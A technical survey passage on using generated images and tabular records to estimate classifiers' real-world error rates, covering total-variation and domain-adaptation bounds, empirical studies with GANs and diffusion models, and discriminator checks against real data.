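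A real generator's design partly determines whether it leaves regions uncovered. If a variational autoencoder or a GAN works from codes of 100 numbers, its possible images form a surface of at most 100 dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so real images could easily lie off that surface. Diffusion models may give positive probability density to every possible image, and Odunlami and colleagues consider their case less clear. Even then, the density could be so low in some regions that the problem with one-in-a-million bubbles would return. Odunlami and colleagues conclude that testers can hardly verify coverage in realistic settings.

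The score can be far from the true error rate even when generated images are very close to real ones. The Wasserstein distance, a common measure of closeness, is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that the brightness of the top-left pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, is an even number in every real image and an odd number in every generated one, and that the images are otherwise alike. Changing that pixel by one step in each image would turn one set into the other, so the Wasserstein distance is tiny. But the two sets have no image in common, so their TV is 1. A classifier that checks this pixel could be right on every generated image and wrong on every real one.

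### Experiments with constructed and ordinary classifiers

Odunlami and colleagues first tested their theory with points in a plane, where they could control coverage. In one experiment, the generated points filled a disc and the real points filled a ring inside it. Networks trained on generated points improved about as fast as those trained on real points, but their results varied more when the training set was small.

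Another experiment started with identical distributions and gradually moved the generated points away. When the points moved across the boundary between the two classes, one class disappeared from the training data and the true error rate rose almost in a single step to the level of guessing. At one distance close to that step, the best runs still matched the Bayes classifier while the worst were no better than chance. When the points moved along the boundary instead, both classes remained in the training data, and the typical network did much better than chance even after the distributions had stopped overlapping. The harm from missing coverage therefore depends on where the missing inputs lie, which a tester usually doesn't know.

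They then turned to photographs, taking 10,400 from eight ImageNet categories (four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear) and having a vision-language model caption each one. Four recent image generators (FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0) used the captions as prompts. The first three recreated the full set, but HunyuanImage recreated only 1,000 images because of its cost, for a total of 32,200 generated images. Since the captions match the content, the real and generated images should differ mainly in how they look.

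A network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones was right almost every time. Near-perfect accuracy on a finite sample suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two distributions have no overlap. It does imply that TV is close to 1, which makes the TV bound useless here. However, the network may have relied on traces of how the images were produced that have nothing to do with cats or bears. A classifier that ignored those traces could still do equally well on both kinds of image.

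To find out how large the gap could be, Odunlami and colleagues trained a network on generated images with the right labels and real images with the wrong ones. Its error rate was about 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. If the generated images had covered the real ones, the two sets of labels would have conflicted, and with enough data no network could have fit both. The result strengthens the evidence that the distributions are largely separate.

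No developer would train a classifier on deliberately wrong labels, and Odunlami and colleagues say that normal training would almost certainly never produce such a network. But a developer who trains and tests on the same generator's output runs a greater risk of a gap between the score on generated data and the true error rate than one who trains on real data, because neither step checks how the classifier handles real images. A system that reacts to the difference between test inputs and real ones could also show such a gap.

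Errors on generated images predicted errors on real ones much better for ordinary networks. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks of different designs from 14 families on generated images alone, then measured their errors on both kinds of image. For each generator, networks that made more errors on generated images also tended to make more on real ones. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation (r² = 0.92).

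This is encouraging for comparisons between models, but two error rates can have a strong linear relationship without being similar. If every network's error rate were three times as high on real images as on generated ones, the correlation would be perfect, but the measured error rate would be only a third of the true one. A tester needs some real data to fit the line that relates the two. Odunlami and colleagues attribute the correlation to built-in tendencies of neural networks, since the data appear to overlap too little to explain it. They leave open why typical networks do so much better than the worst case.

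### A limit on how quickly answers change

The constructed classifier has to switch its answer abruptly between generated and real images that may be almost identical. A Lipschitz constraint rules this out by limiting how quickly the classifier's output can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d.

Let g(x) be the classifier's score, which is positive when it chooses one class and negative when it chooses the other. Let g*(x) be the true log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. Odunlami and colleagues assume that g and g* are Lipschitz, with constants L and L*, and that neither label's probability ever falls below some positive minimum. Take a generated input x on which f agrees with the Bayes classifier. The two will continue to agree on every input closer to x than

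r(x) = the smaller of |g(x)|/L and |g*(x)|/L*,

because neither score can reach zero within that distance. If g(x) is 3 and L is 2, the classifier's answer cannot change within a distance of 1.5. If g*(x) is 1 and L* is 1, the more probable label cannot change within a distance of 1. So r(x) is 1.

Let U be the set of inputs that are within reach of at least one such generated input. The theorem is

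R_P(f) − R_P(Bayes classifier) ≤ Pr[x is not in U], for x from P.

This guarantee can hold even when no real input is identical to a generated one, as long as the real inputs are close enough to generated ones. Under similar assumptions, the loss on real data exceeds the loss on generated data by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Lowering L reduces the constant but also makes the classifier less able to fit the data. Odunlami and colleagues recommend using the bound based on U in practice, because the proof of the Wasserstein bound includes very pessimistic steps.

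A tester could check only some of these conditions. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a distance gives an upper limit on L. In a small test of their theorem, Odunlami and colleagues kept this product at chosen values by restricting the weights of a three-layer network. In a network with 50 layers that could each double a distance, the product would be 2^50, or about 10^15, and r(x) would be practically zero. The network's actual L might be far lower, but the tester would have to prove it.

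The conditions on the true labels are harder to check. In the small test, the researchers knew g* and L* because they had written the labelling rule. For a tissue patch, nobody knows how quickly the probability of a tumour changes with the pixels. The assumption of a minimum probability also excludes any image whose label is certain. Estimating the share of deployment inputs outside U requires real inputs from P, but not their labels. For a realistic image classifier, the theorem helps explain why good results on generated data might carry over, but it does not yet give the tester a usable number.

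### Bounds for restricted classes of classifier

TV takes every possible event into account, including sets of images that no practical classifier could single out. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) derived a bound that ignores such events. They studied classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another, such as a spam filter trained on some people's email and given to a new user. They also objected to TV because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions.

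Suppose that f belongs to a class of classifiers H. Let D_H(P, Q) be the largest difference between P and Q in the probability that two members of H disagree with each other. (This is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence.) Let h* be the member of H with the lowest combined error rate on P and Q, and let λ be that combined rate, R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*). Then

R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + D_H(P, Q) + λ.

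The proof has three steps:

1. If f is wrong on an input from P, either h* is wrong too or f and h* disagree. So R_P(f) is at most R_P(h*) plus the probability under P that they disagree.
2. The probability that f and h* disagree is at most D_H(P, Q) higher under P than under Q.
3. If f and h* disagree on an input from Q, at least one of them is wrong. So the probability of this is at most R_Q(f) + R_Q(h*).

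Adding these together gives the bound. D_H cannot be larger than TV, and a tester can estimate it from unlabelled samples if H is simple enough. But the allowance for sampling error is large. It depends on the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different ways the classifiers in H can label a set of points, which is 101 for linear classifiers on 100 features. With 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the formula of Ben-David and colleagues adds about 63 percentage points to the bound. With ten million from each, it still adds about seven, which is too many to be useful for a classifier that is wrong about 1% of the time.

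Labels from P are needed to estimate λ. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases of interest, but it need not be. Suppose that a generator's images are perfect but it labels one harmless kind of cell, which appears in 2% of patches, as a tumour. D_H is then zero, but every classifier is wrong about those patches under either P or Q, so λ is at least 2%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise warns that bringing two distributions closer may not be enough when no single classifier has low error on both.

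For deep networks, the restriction to H may exclude almost nothing. *G2R Bound* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) considered classifiers trained on images from a GAN. A sufficiently expressive class will contain a network that outputs "yes" for every real image and "no" for every generated one. If the class also contains a classifier that always outputs "no", the two disagree on all real images and on no generated ones. D_H is then 1, and the bound allows any error rate up to 100%.

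Chang and colleagues therefore replaced the search over all pairs in H with a single pair, the classifier under study and h*. Their GAN-to-real bound, or G2R bound, is

R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + λ + |Pr_Q[f ≠ h*] − Pr_P[f ≠ h*]|.

The last term is never larger than D_H and can be much smaller, because a network may distinguish real images from generated ones by differences that don't affect the outputs of f or h*. To estimate the bound, Chang and colleagues approximated h* by training another network on real and generated images together.

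They tested the bound with LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. In one set of experiments, they used images generated at successive stages of a GAN's training. As the images improved, the classifier's error on real images fell, and so did the disagreement term. In another set, they varied how strongly training pushed the GAN to produce images that matched their labels. Better matching reduced λ and the error on real images, while the disagreement term showed no clear relationship to that error. The error on real images never exceeded the G2R bound in either set. The version of the bound with D_H was much looser and often did not change with the error on real images.

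To obtain these estimates, however, Chang and colleagues used 50,000 labelled real images for training and 10,000 for testing. With 10,000 labelled images from P, a tester could measure the true error rate directly, and if it were around 10%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.6 percentage points either way. In such a case, the bound is more useful for diagnosis. A large disagreement term points to a difference in the images that affects the classifier's answers, while a large λ suggests that the generator's labels conflict with the real ones.

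## How well generated test sets have predicted accuracy

Researchers test how well generated data predict a classifier's accuracy by scoring the classifier on both generated data and held-out real data, then comparing the results. These tests are needed because theoretical worst cases reveal little about how ordinary generators and classifiers behave. Predicting accuracy is easiest when the real data come from the same source as the generator's training data, harder for groups with few real examples, and hardest for populations that differ from the source.

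### Test data from the same source

In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tried the simplest case. They trained a GAN on the same images as the classifier, generated a labelled set of similar size and class balance, and used the classifier's accuracy on that set to predict its accuracy on the real test set. Neither model was trained on the test set.

They made forecasts for networks of many designs, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet, using one GAN for each dataset. The forecasts had an R² of 0.804 on CIFAR-10 and 0.918 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Researchers often calculate R² after fitting a line to the results, but here it measures how close the forecasts themselves came to the real accuracies. A value of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means forecasts no better than giving every network the average accuracy. The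 forecasts also put about 93% of pairs of CIFAR-10 networks in the right order, and about 90% of pairs of Tiny ImageNet networks. (These percentages follow from the reported Kendall's τ of 0.851 and 0.803, since the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2 when there are no ties.)

R² depends on how much the networks' accuracies vary, so it does not by itself show how many points a typical forecast was off by. An R² of 0.804 would mean a typical error of about 1.3 points if the accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points, and about 4.4 points if the standard deviation were 10.

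The result is still surprisingly good for a GAN that learned only from the classifier's own training images. Zhang and colleagues investigated this by comparing the features that each classifier computes just before its final layer. For each class, they measured the Fréchet distance between two sets of images in these features, then added up the distances. In all 216 ResNets they examined, the generated images were closer to the test images than the training images were. In the 162 networks that classified at least 97% of their training images correctly, the generated images were also closer to the test images than to the training images.

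One possible explanation is that a network that has fitted its training images almost perfectly represents them in an unusual way, for example as very tight clusters. Images it was not trained on, real or generated, would be more scattered. The generated images could then be good substitutes for new real ones without matching them in every respect. Zhang and colleagues say they know of no theory that fully explains their results.

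The GAN method was also tested on tasks from a 2020 competition, *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Entrants received trained networks and their training data, and had to predict how far each network's accuracy would fall between training and test images. The score measured how much information the predictions gave about the actual drop, beyond what the network's settings already provided. The GAN method beat the top three teams' solutions on four of the six tasks attempted. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, it scored 62.6, against 52.6 for the best of those solutions. It lost on a set of house-number classifiers, with 34.7 against 48.3, and on one of two sets trained on CINIC-10, another collection of small photographs.

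Zhang and colleagues left out two of the competition's eight tasks, which covered flower species and pet breeds. The training sets for these tasks were small and had very uneven class sizes, and the GAN would have needed a lot of adjustment to work on them. Testers would most want more data in these conditions. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the GAN's standard settings may have favoured the tasks on which it did best, because its designers had probably tuned those settings for images like the ones in CIFAR-10.

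A further test used 756 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or the 100-class CIFAR-100. This time the researchers fitted a line to predict real accuracy from generated-data accuracy, using additional networks whose real accuracy they knew. With the best GAN, the adjusted R² was at least 0.98 in all three groups of networks, compared with 0.87 to 0.97 for the best earlier method. Without the line, R² was still at least 0.928.

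The same experiment showed that a generator's predictions can be less accurate for some classifiers than for others. Half of the CIFAR-100 networks had been trained on randomly cropped and flipped images as well as the originals. Applying the same changes to the GAN's real training images, but not to its generated images, made the predictions much worse for networks trained only on the originals and hardly changed them for the rest. A tester who used this GAN to compare the two groups would have been misled, and could not have detected the error from the scores alone. Leaving the GAN's training images unaltered solved the problem.

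Newer generators also produce images that CIFAR-10 classifiers recognise. *GenSyn10* (2026) combines 60,000 images from three modern generators, and the best classifier trained on real CIFAR-10 images correctly classified 96.86% of the generated images it was tested on. This high score shows that the images usually contain the requested object. Judging how well they predict accuracy on real images would also require comparing each classifier's scores on the two kinds of image.

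### Model selection with generated data

Many testers only need to choose the best of several models. According to *Synthetic Data* (2022), it is enough in that case for the models to rank in the same order on generated and real data, but if analysts will use a model directly on real data, its accuracy on generated data should reflect its real accuracy. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) shows that comparing models trained on generated data can rank them correctly even when the generated and real distributions differ.

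Privacy is a common reason for choosing models this way. A hospital that cannot share its scans could give an outside company generated ones and ask it to find the best model. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) tests two versions of this arrangement on CIFAR-10. In the easier version, the company also trains the final model on generated images, so the test is whether such models rank similarly on generated and real test images. In the harder version, the company finds the best settings and the hospital uses them to train a new model on its real images. The researchers trained each model separately on 50,000 real images and on 50,000 generated ones, and concluded that settings chosen on generated data can carry over to the private data.

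Using one generator for both training and testing can favour the wrong model. A flexible model may learn peculiarities of that generator that raise its test score but are of no use on real data. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) reports that when analysts treat generated examples as real, the number of examples has a large effect on model evaluation and selection. A tester who doubles the generated dataset could therefore choose a different model without having learned anything new about the real data.

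### Small groups and specified shifts

The GAN study had plenty of real test images, so there was no practical need for generated ones. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, by van Breugel and colleagues, deals with groups that have little real test data. It introduces 3S Testing (synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing), which trains CTGAN, a GAN for tabular data, on the real test set.

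3S Testing, which tests a classifier on generated data, was evaluated on five medical and financial datasets, with groups based on race, ethnicity or employment. Accuracy on a much larger real dataset, which the generator had not learned from, served as the "true" accuracy for each group. The generated data gave more accurate estimates than either the ordinary real test set or model-based metrics, a method that models how the classifier's scores vary within each group, particularly for small groups such as racial minorities. The estimates also varied less from one random test set to another. Adding the real test data to the generated data combined the advantages of both.

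For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the paper reports an average error in estimated accuracy of 11.9 (presumably in percentage points) with generated data and 20.3 with the real test set, across three kinds of classifier. If a classifier is right for 80% of a group, its measured accuracy will be off by about 20 points on average when it is tested on three real people from that group, and by about 12 points when it is tested on eight. So the generator reduced the error about as much as adding roughly five real people per group would have. That is useful when no more people are available, but an average error of 12 points is still too large to tell whether a group's error rate is 10% or 20%.

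To warn users about such errors, van Breugel and colleagues used the disagreement between five or ten generators to compute an interval around each estimate. Over 20 random splits of the data, these intervals were narrower than those from the baselines and contained the true value more often. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of generators, so the other experiments used only one.

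Intervals that are good on average may still be misleading for the rarest groups. For example, a test set of 2,000 people might include 200 people over 75 and 100 Black people, but only three who are both. A generator can produce thousands of records for Black people over 75, but apart from those three people, it has to rely on what it has learned about older people of other races and younger Black people. If the classifier's accuracy is five points lower than usual in each of the larger groups, its accuracy on the generated records might be about ten points lower than usual. The real drop could be 30 points, for instance because older Black people's medical histories are more often incomplete, and three records would provide very little evidence of that.

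The problem is worse for values missing from the data. A generator trained on people up to age 85 may extend a trend to age 95, where it may not hold. If a hospital code never appeared in training, the data contain no information about that hospital's patients. Several generators trained on the same 2,000 people are also likely to fill such gaps in similar ways, so their intervals could be narrow and wrong.

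Van Breugel and colleagues next considered changes in the whole population, at first assuming no knowledge of the change. They altered the distribution of one column at a time, such as age, and kept its relationship with the other columns fixed. Rejection sampling can do this with real data by discarding records until the rest have the desired distribution. It often leaves very few records, and its average error ranged from 15.9 to 25.1 points across the five datasets. Generated data gave lower errors on average for both small and large changes. But by design, these experiments changed only one column's distribution at a time, whereas two real hospitals may differ in many ways at once.

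The most demanding test involved a real change of population. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier and the generator on records of US cancer patients, then estimated the classifiers' accuracy on UK patients. They took the distribution of some columns from the UK data and had the generator fill in the rest. The estimates from generated data were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 for the ordinary US test set and 18.0 for rejection sampling. Three methods designed for this problem, which had access to all the UK columns except the labels, were off by 20.1 to 24.9 points. Only the generated data ranked the seven classifiers correctly.

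These results are impressive, but the comparison is partly unfair to the specialised methods. Those methods rely on a classifier's confidence scores, so the authors suggest they may not suit the mostly non-neural classifiers in this test. Generated data also did not always give the most accurate estimate. For AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple rules, its estimate was off by 5.1 points, compared with 2.8 for rejection sampling.

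The method assumes that patients with the same values in the known columns are otherwise alike, and the small errors suggest that this was close enough to true for these datasets. The estimates also improved as the researchers used more British columns. But a tester preparing for a third country would not know whether the assumption held there until they had some labelled records from that country.

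### A generated cohort of chest scans

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested the idea on medical images with a more modern generator. They trained Stable Diffusion further on chest CT scans, using prompts that gave the patient's age, sex and COVID-19 status. They generated a test set of 16,761 slices (single cross-sections of the chest) to match a real test set of the same size. They used both sets to test five versions of a classifier trained on real scans.

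Average accuracy was 0.9960 on real slices and 0.9869 on generated ones, so the error rate was more than three times as high on generated slices (1.31% versus 0.40%). A hospital that tested on generated slices and required an error rate below 1% would reject a classifier that easily met the requirement on real slices.

Part of the gap came from slices near the classifier's decision threshold. By default, the classifier diagnoses COVID-19 when it calculates a probability above 0.5. In a separate check, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.24, the best value on real validation data. This reduced the gap in the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.025 to 0.013. Choosing the threshold on the generated test set itself reduced the gap further, to 0.008. The researchers advise against this because it would fit the classifier to the generated data and hide some of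 the real difference.

For individual groups, they used a larger real set of 71,037 slices as the truth and asked whether the small real set or a large generated set came closer to it. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. They divided patients by sex and age, and separated the groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set from the rest:

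| Group's size in the small real set | Average MCC error, generated data | Average MCC error, small real set |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 slices | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 slices or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

Generated data did better than real data where real data were scarce, and worse elsewhere. The cut-off of 1,500 slices would represent only around 17 patients, since the small real set contained 16,761 slices from 187 patients, or about 90 each. Ibrahim and colleagues expect the cut-off to differ for other generators and recommend checking it against real data each time.

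It is harder to explain why the generated data had larger errors in the larger groups. The size of the real set should not affect these errors, because the researchers can generate as many slices as they like. The study had only ten groups, so the pattern may be partly due to chance. The errors within groups are also much larger than the gap of 0.035 in MCC between the two complete test sets of 16,761 slices, so close agreement overall does not guarantee close agreement within groups.

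The generated data were better at identifying which groups the classifier served worst. For the seven groups the researchers could evaluate, the generated data gave the same order as the large real set on both MCC and recall, the share of COVID-19 cases detected. The small real set's rank correlations were 0.61 for MCC and 0.68 for recall. On a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, the generated data's rank correlation was only 0.43. All these figures compare patient groups for one type of classifier, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether generated scans can also rank different classifiers.

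The study has two weaknesses as a model of real testing. First, both real test sets came from a pool in which about 72% of the slices (62,829) had been used to train the generator. The generator had therefore learned from many of the scans that supplied the "true" answers, which makes the agreement less impressive. Second, a tester with that many labelled scans would have little need for the generator.

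The other weakness is that the generated slices may not match the requested age. A separate classifier used to check them identified the requested sex in about 85% of slices, but the requested age group in only 33–37%, where guessing among the five age groups would be right 20% of the time. The age classifier may have been poor, since age is difficult to judge from a slice of the chest. But many slices requested for patients over 80 may also not look like those of such patients, in which case the estimates for that group would be based on images that don't represent it.

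### A failure with tabular data

Plein, Turcotte and colleagues (2026), in *SecretFan*, obtained far worse estimates using a fuzzer, a program that produces random inputs in a specified format, instead of a neural network trained to write the records. They wanted organisations to be able to share artificial versions of private tables. They trained discriminators to tell real records from generated ones and used them to select the most convincing results. The fuzzer then altered and recombined these to make more, and the researchers trained new discriminators on the improved records.

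For five classification tasks, they trained models on the original data and tested them on both original and generated records. The accuracies were:

| Task | Original test data | Generated test data |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.2% | 60.6% |
| Bank deposit | 89.7% | 65.5% |
| Loan status | 93.1% | 58.9% |
| Passing the bar exam | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| Heart disease | 85.2% | 63.9% |

The generated data made every classifier look much worse than it was and removed almost all the useful differences between their results. The bar exam model made no mistakes on real records, yet on generated ones it was about as accurate as the income model. Results were mixed for three tasks that involved predicting a number. R² fell only from 0.84 to 0.77 for school grades, but from 0.91 to 0.24 for the fuel consumption of cars.

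Wrong labels are one possible cause. The fuzzer generates the label like any other column, so a record can look realistic even if its label is wrong. For the loan data, 2.3% of generated records matched a real one on every column except the label. The true share of wrong labels could be much higher, because most generated records have no real counterpart to check against. For wrong labels alone to explain an accuracy of 58.9%, about 40% of the labels would have to be wrong, assuming that the label errors were independent of the model's mistakes and that its underlying error rate stayed at 6.9%. The records probably had other faults as well.

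The usual checks would not have caught this. Plein and colleagues compared the real and generated data one column at a time, and judged the numerical columns very similar for the income, bank and loan data. But a classifier depends on how the columns relate to one another and to the label. A generated table could have exactly the right proportions of ages, incomes and unpaid loans, yet assign the unpaid loans to the wrong people.

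Models trained and tested on generated records were right 86–96% of the time, and at least 89% of the time on four of the five tasks. This shows that the fuzzer produced consistent patterns, but they differed from the patterns in the original data. These failures show that records can pass a discriminator and still make a poor test set. They can't be used to estimate how often a GAN or diffusion model would do as badly, because a fuzzer is not a learned generative model.

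### Images edited one attribute at a time

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* describes a way to test classifiers on edited versions of real images. A variational autoencoder converts an X-ray into a code, the recorded scanner or sex is changed, and the code is turned back into an image. The rest of the code stays the same, so the result should resemble the same patient on a different scanner, for example. Because the disease label comes from the real patient, it is less likely to be wrong than a label for an invented patient.

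The researchers trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one scanner manufacturer or patients of one sex, and tested them on the other. The correlation between predicted and real changes in performance was 0.93 when the scanner changed, 0.85 when the patients' sex changed, and 0.95 when both changed.

Changes in accuracy were harder to predict for mammograms. Classifiers trained on images from one scanner model had to sort mammograms from three other models into four categories of breast density. The edited images predicted the direction of change correctly in 96% of cases, but the correlation was only 0.69 and they underestimated the size of the drop. For one older scanner, the average error in the predicted change in AUC was 0.031, barely better than the 0.033 from simply altering the images' brightness curve.

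All these tests had real images of the target condition. The autoencoder was trained on X-rays or mammograms from the target scanners, without diagnoses. A manufacturer that has not yet built a scanner could not provide such images. The researchers also selected the real comparison images to match the mix of diagnoses in the original test set. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the scanner, but a new hospital may have both a new scanner and sicker patients. The researchers therefore limit their conclusion to specific changes represented in the generator's training data.

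In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of changes to generated images. They attached small adjustable components to Stable Diffusion, each of which adds one condition to images of one class. Increasing a component's strength could turn light snowfall into snow that nearly buried the object. The benchmark covers 14 kinds of weather and artistic style at five strengths, for 100 ImageNet classes, and they used it to test more than 40 classifiers.

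Strong changes can remove the object from an image, so the benchmark needs a filter to discard such images. A common filter, based on how well an image matches its written description, rejected 36% of the valid images in a hand-labelled sample. Many of these were hard to classify, so rejecting them understated the drop in a classifier's accuracy. The team's own filter also compared each altered image with its original. It rejected only 12% of valid images, and the resulting drops in accuracy were close to those on images that people had checked.

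Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather images with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs of ten kinds of object under difficult conditions. They trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs from the same collection. Its accuracy stayed at about 95% in mild generated snow, rain and fog and fell as conditions worsened, but it remained higher than on the real bad-weather photographs. They suggest that weather only partly explains the lower accuracy on the real photographs, which were also noisier or differed in quality and size.

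That makes the generated images better for studying the effect of snow on its own, but forecasting accuracy requires including the difficulties that accompany snow. A camera on a snowy road may also have a wet lens and poor light, and the classifier will have to handle all of them together. Changing one attribute at a time could easily make the classifier look safer than it is, even if the generated snow is perfectly realistic.

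The classifiers' ranking sometimes depended on how strongly the images were changed. On images given the style of a painting, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) lost less accuracy than the other designs when the change was weak but more when it was strong. A tester would therefore need to know how strong the change will be in deployment before using the results to choose a classifier.

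### Ranking classifiers and estimating their error rates

A generated test set can put classifiers in the right order while getting all their error rates wrong. Let b(f) = R_Q(f) − R_P(f) be the amount by which the generated-data error rate overstates the true error rate of classifier f. For two classifiers f and g,

R_Q(f) − R_Q(g) = [R_P(f) − R_P(g)] + [b(f) − b(g)].

If the generator adds the same amount to both error rates, the last bracket is zero and the estimated difference between the classifiers is exactly right. For example, true error rates of 1% and 2% might appear as 4% and 5%. If the two biases differ, the classifiers are still ranked correctly unless that difference outweighs the true difference in their error rates.

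Accurate error estimates can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. If two classifiers have true error rates of 1.00% and 1.05%, and their error rates on generated data are 1.04% and 1.01%, both estimates are within 0.04 points of the true rate but the order is wrong. This usually matters little, because the classifiers are almost equally good. Ranking errors matter more when the generator strongly favours one type of classifier, as the GAN trained on altered images did. In an extreme case, Odunlami and colleagues trained a network to fail only on real images, and it would rank near the top in any test on generated ones.

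A high correlation does not establish that a ranking is reliable. In the X-ray experiment with two scanner manufacturers, the correlation was 0.93, but Kendall's τ was 0.49, which means that only about 75% of pairs were in the right order. Performance fell on one manufacturer's images and rose on the other's. The edited images reproduced this large difference, which probably accounts for much of the correlation but does not help a developer choose among three similar classifiers for the same scanner.

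Classifiers are also easier to rank when their accuracies differ widely. Zhang and colleagues used networks with different designs and training settings, some of which were probably much better than others. A developer's final candidates may differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Generated data that rank 93% of pairs correctly in a varied collection may do little better than chance on those candidates.

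Absolute estimates are more sensitive to the details of generation. Dünkel and colleagues tested the same ResNet-50 on two sets of generated images of the same 100 classes, without adding any difficult conditions. The classifier was right on 68% of images generated from ordinary written prompts, and on 74% after they adjusted the generator's representation of each class to match ImageNet more closely.

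Whether a biased accuracy estimate matters depends on the decision. A developer who will release the best of five classifiers regardless of its accuracy mainly needs the ranking to be correct. A hospital deciding whether a classifier is safe enough needs its error rate, because even the best of five correctly ranked classifiers could be unsafe. If the bias is similar for all the classifiers, the hospital could measure it on one and subtract it from the estimates for the others, but that requires some labelled real data.

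## Checking and correcting the generator with real data

Testers who use generated data usually also have some real data, perhaps a few hundred labelled examples and a larger number of unlabelled ones. They can use the real data to look for faults in the generator, and sometimes to correct an error estimate that relies on a model's output.

### The discriminator test

The most direct check is to train a discriminator to tell real items from generated ones. The tester mixes equal numbers of each, trains the discriminator on part of the mixture and measures its accuracy on the rest. Let A be the set of items that the discriminator labels as real, and let S(A) and Q(A) be the probabilities that a real item and a generated item fall in A. The discriminator is right about a share S(A) of the real items and a share 1 − Q(A) of the generated ones, so

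accuracy = ½ S(A) + ½ [1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½ [S(A) − Q(A)].

The difference S(A) − Q(A) cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between S and Q, so a discriminator's best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. If a discriminator has accuracy a, TV is therefore at least 2a − 1. For example, an accuracy of 70% means TV is at least 0.4.

A discriminator that does no better than chance gives a lower bound of 0 on TV, which holds for any two distributions. The generator may be excellent, or the discriminator may have had too little data to find the difference. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the bound falls short of TV by twice the discriminator's excess error, which is its error rate minus that of the best possible discriminator. If the best possible discriminator would be right 90% of the time, TV is 0.8, but a discriminator that is right 70% of the time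 gives a bound of only 0.4. The tester doesn't know how accurate the best discriminator would be, so they can't correct for the shortfall.

Sampling error also affects the result. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, add the discriminator's accuracies on the two samples, subtract 1, and then subtract a margin for this error. With 1,000 held-out items of each kind and 70% accuracy on both, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.03, so TV is at least about 0.37.

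Michel and Näf also found that a discriminator can miss a rare difference at the usual decision threshold of 0.5. They compared two sets of 10,000 points in 12 dimensions, drawn from the same distribution except that about 1% of the points in one set came from a cluster some distance away. The discriminator gave each point a probability of belonging to the set with the cluster. With a threshold of 0.5, it found no significant difference (p = 0.65). With a threshold of 0.7, it picked out 75 points from the set with the cluster and only 13 from the other (p = 0.0009). A tester looking for cases the generator omits should therefore try several thresholds, using a method such as Michel and Näf's that corrects for trying more than one.

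*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) recommends training a new discriminator on held-out data instead of reusing the one from a GAN's training. Its tests separated real images from GAN images almost perfectly when they worked directly on pixels. The difference can be smaller with modern generators. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18 distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from the output of each of five diffusion models better than chance, but less accurately when the diffusion model was trained on more of the photographs.

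High discriminator accuracy shows that TV is large but, as with the generated pictures of cats and bears, the difference may not affect the classifier under test. To focus on differences that might affect it, a tester can give the discriminator a small set of features, such as those the classifier uses. This still gives a valid bound on TV, because reducing the data to features cannot increase the distance between two distributions.

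The opposite mistake is to leave out the labels. Wrong labels add to TV, but a discriminator can detect them only if it receives each image together with its label.

### Why there is no matching upper bound

A guarantee about the classifier requires an upper bound on TV, and samples alone cannot provide a useful one for complex data. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely real images with no pattern to them, and the generator can produce only a random 1% of them. TV is 0.99, and a discriminator with a list of that 1% would correctly label 99.5% of an even mix of real and generated images. But if a tester draws 10,000 real images and 10,000 generated ones, the generated batch will contain a repeat in only about one test in 200. Without a repeat, the samples don't distinguish this generator from a perfect one, so no calculation from them can rule out a TV of 0.99.

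Real images have patterns, and a tester can get an upper bound by making an assumption about them, such as that similar images have similar probabilities. This may work for tables with two or three columns, where samples fill the space fairly densely. When images have thousands of pixels, almost every new one is far from all the images the tester already has, so the assumption would have to be very strong.

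A sample of real data can also miss rare cases entirely. If a kind of input makes up a share p of real data, the probability that n real examples include none of that kind is (1 − p)^n. For a kind that appears once in 10,000 images, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 90% of the time. One such kind can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, but a hundred of them make up 1% of the data and could double the error rate of a classifier that is wrong on 1% of everything else. The sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these images, nearly all of different kinds, so a discriminator would have very little to learn from.

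### Lower bounds from classifiers' error rates

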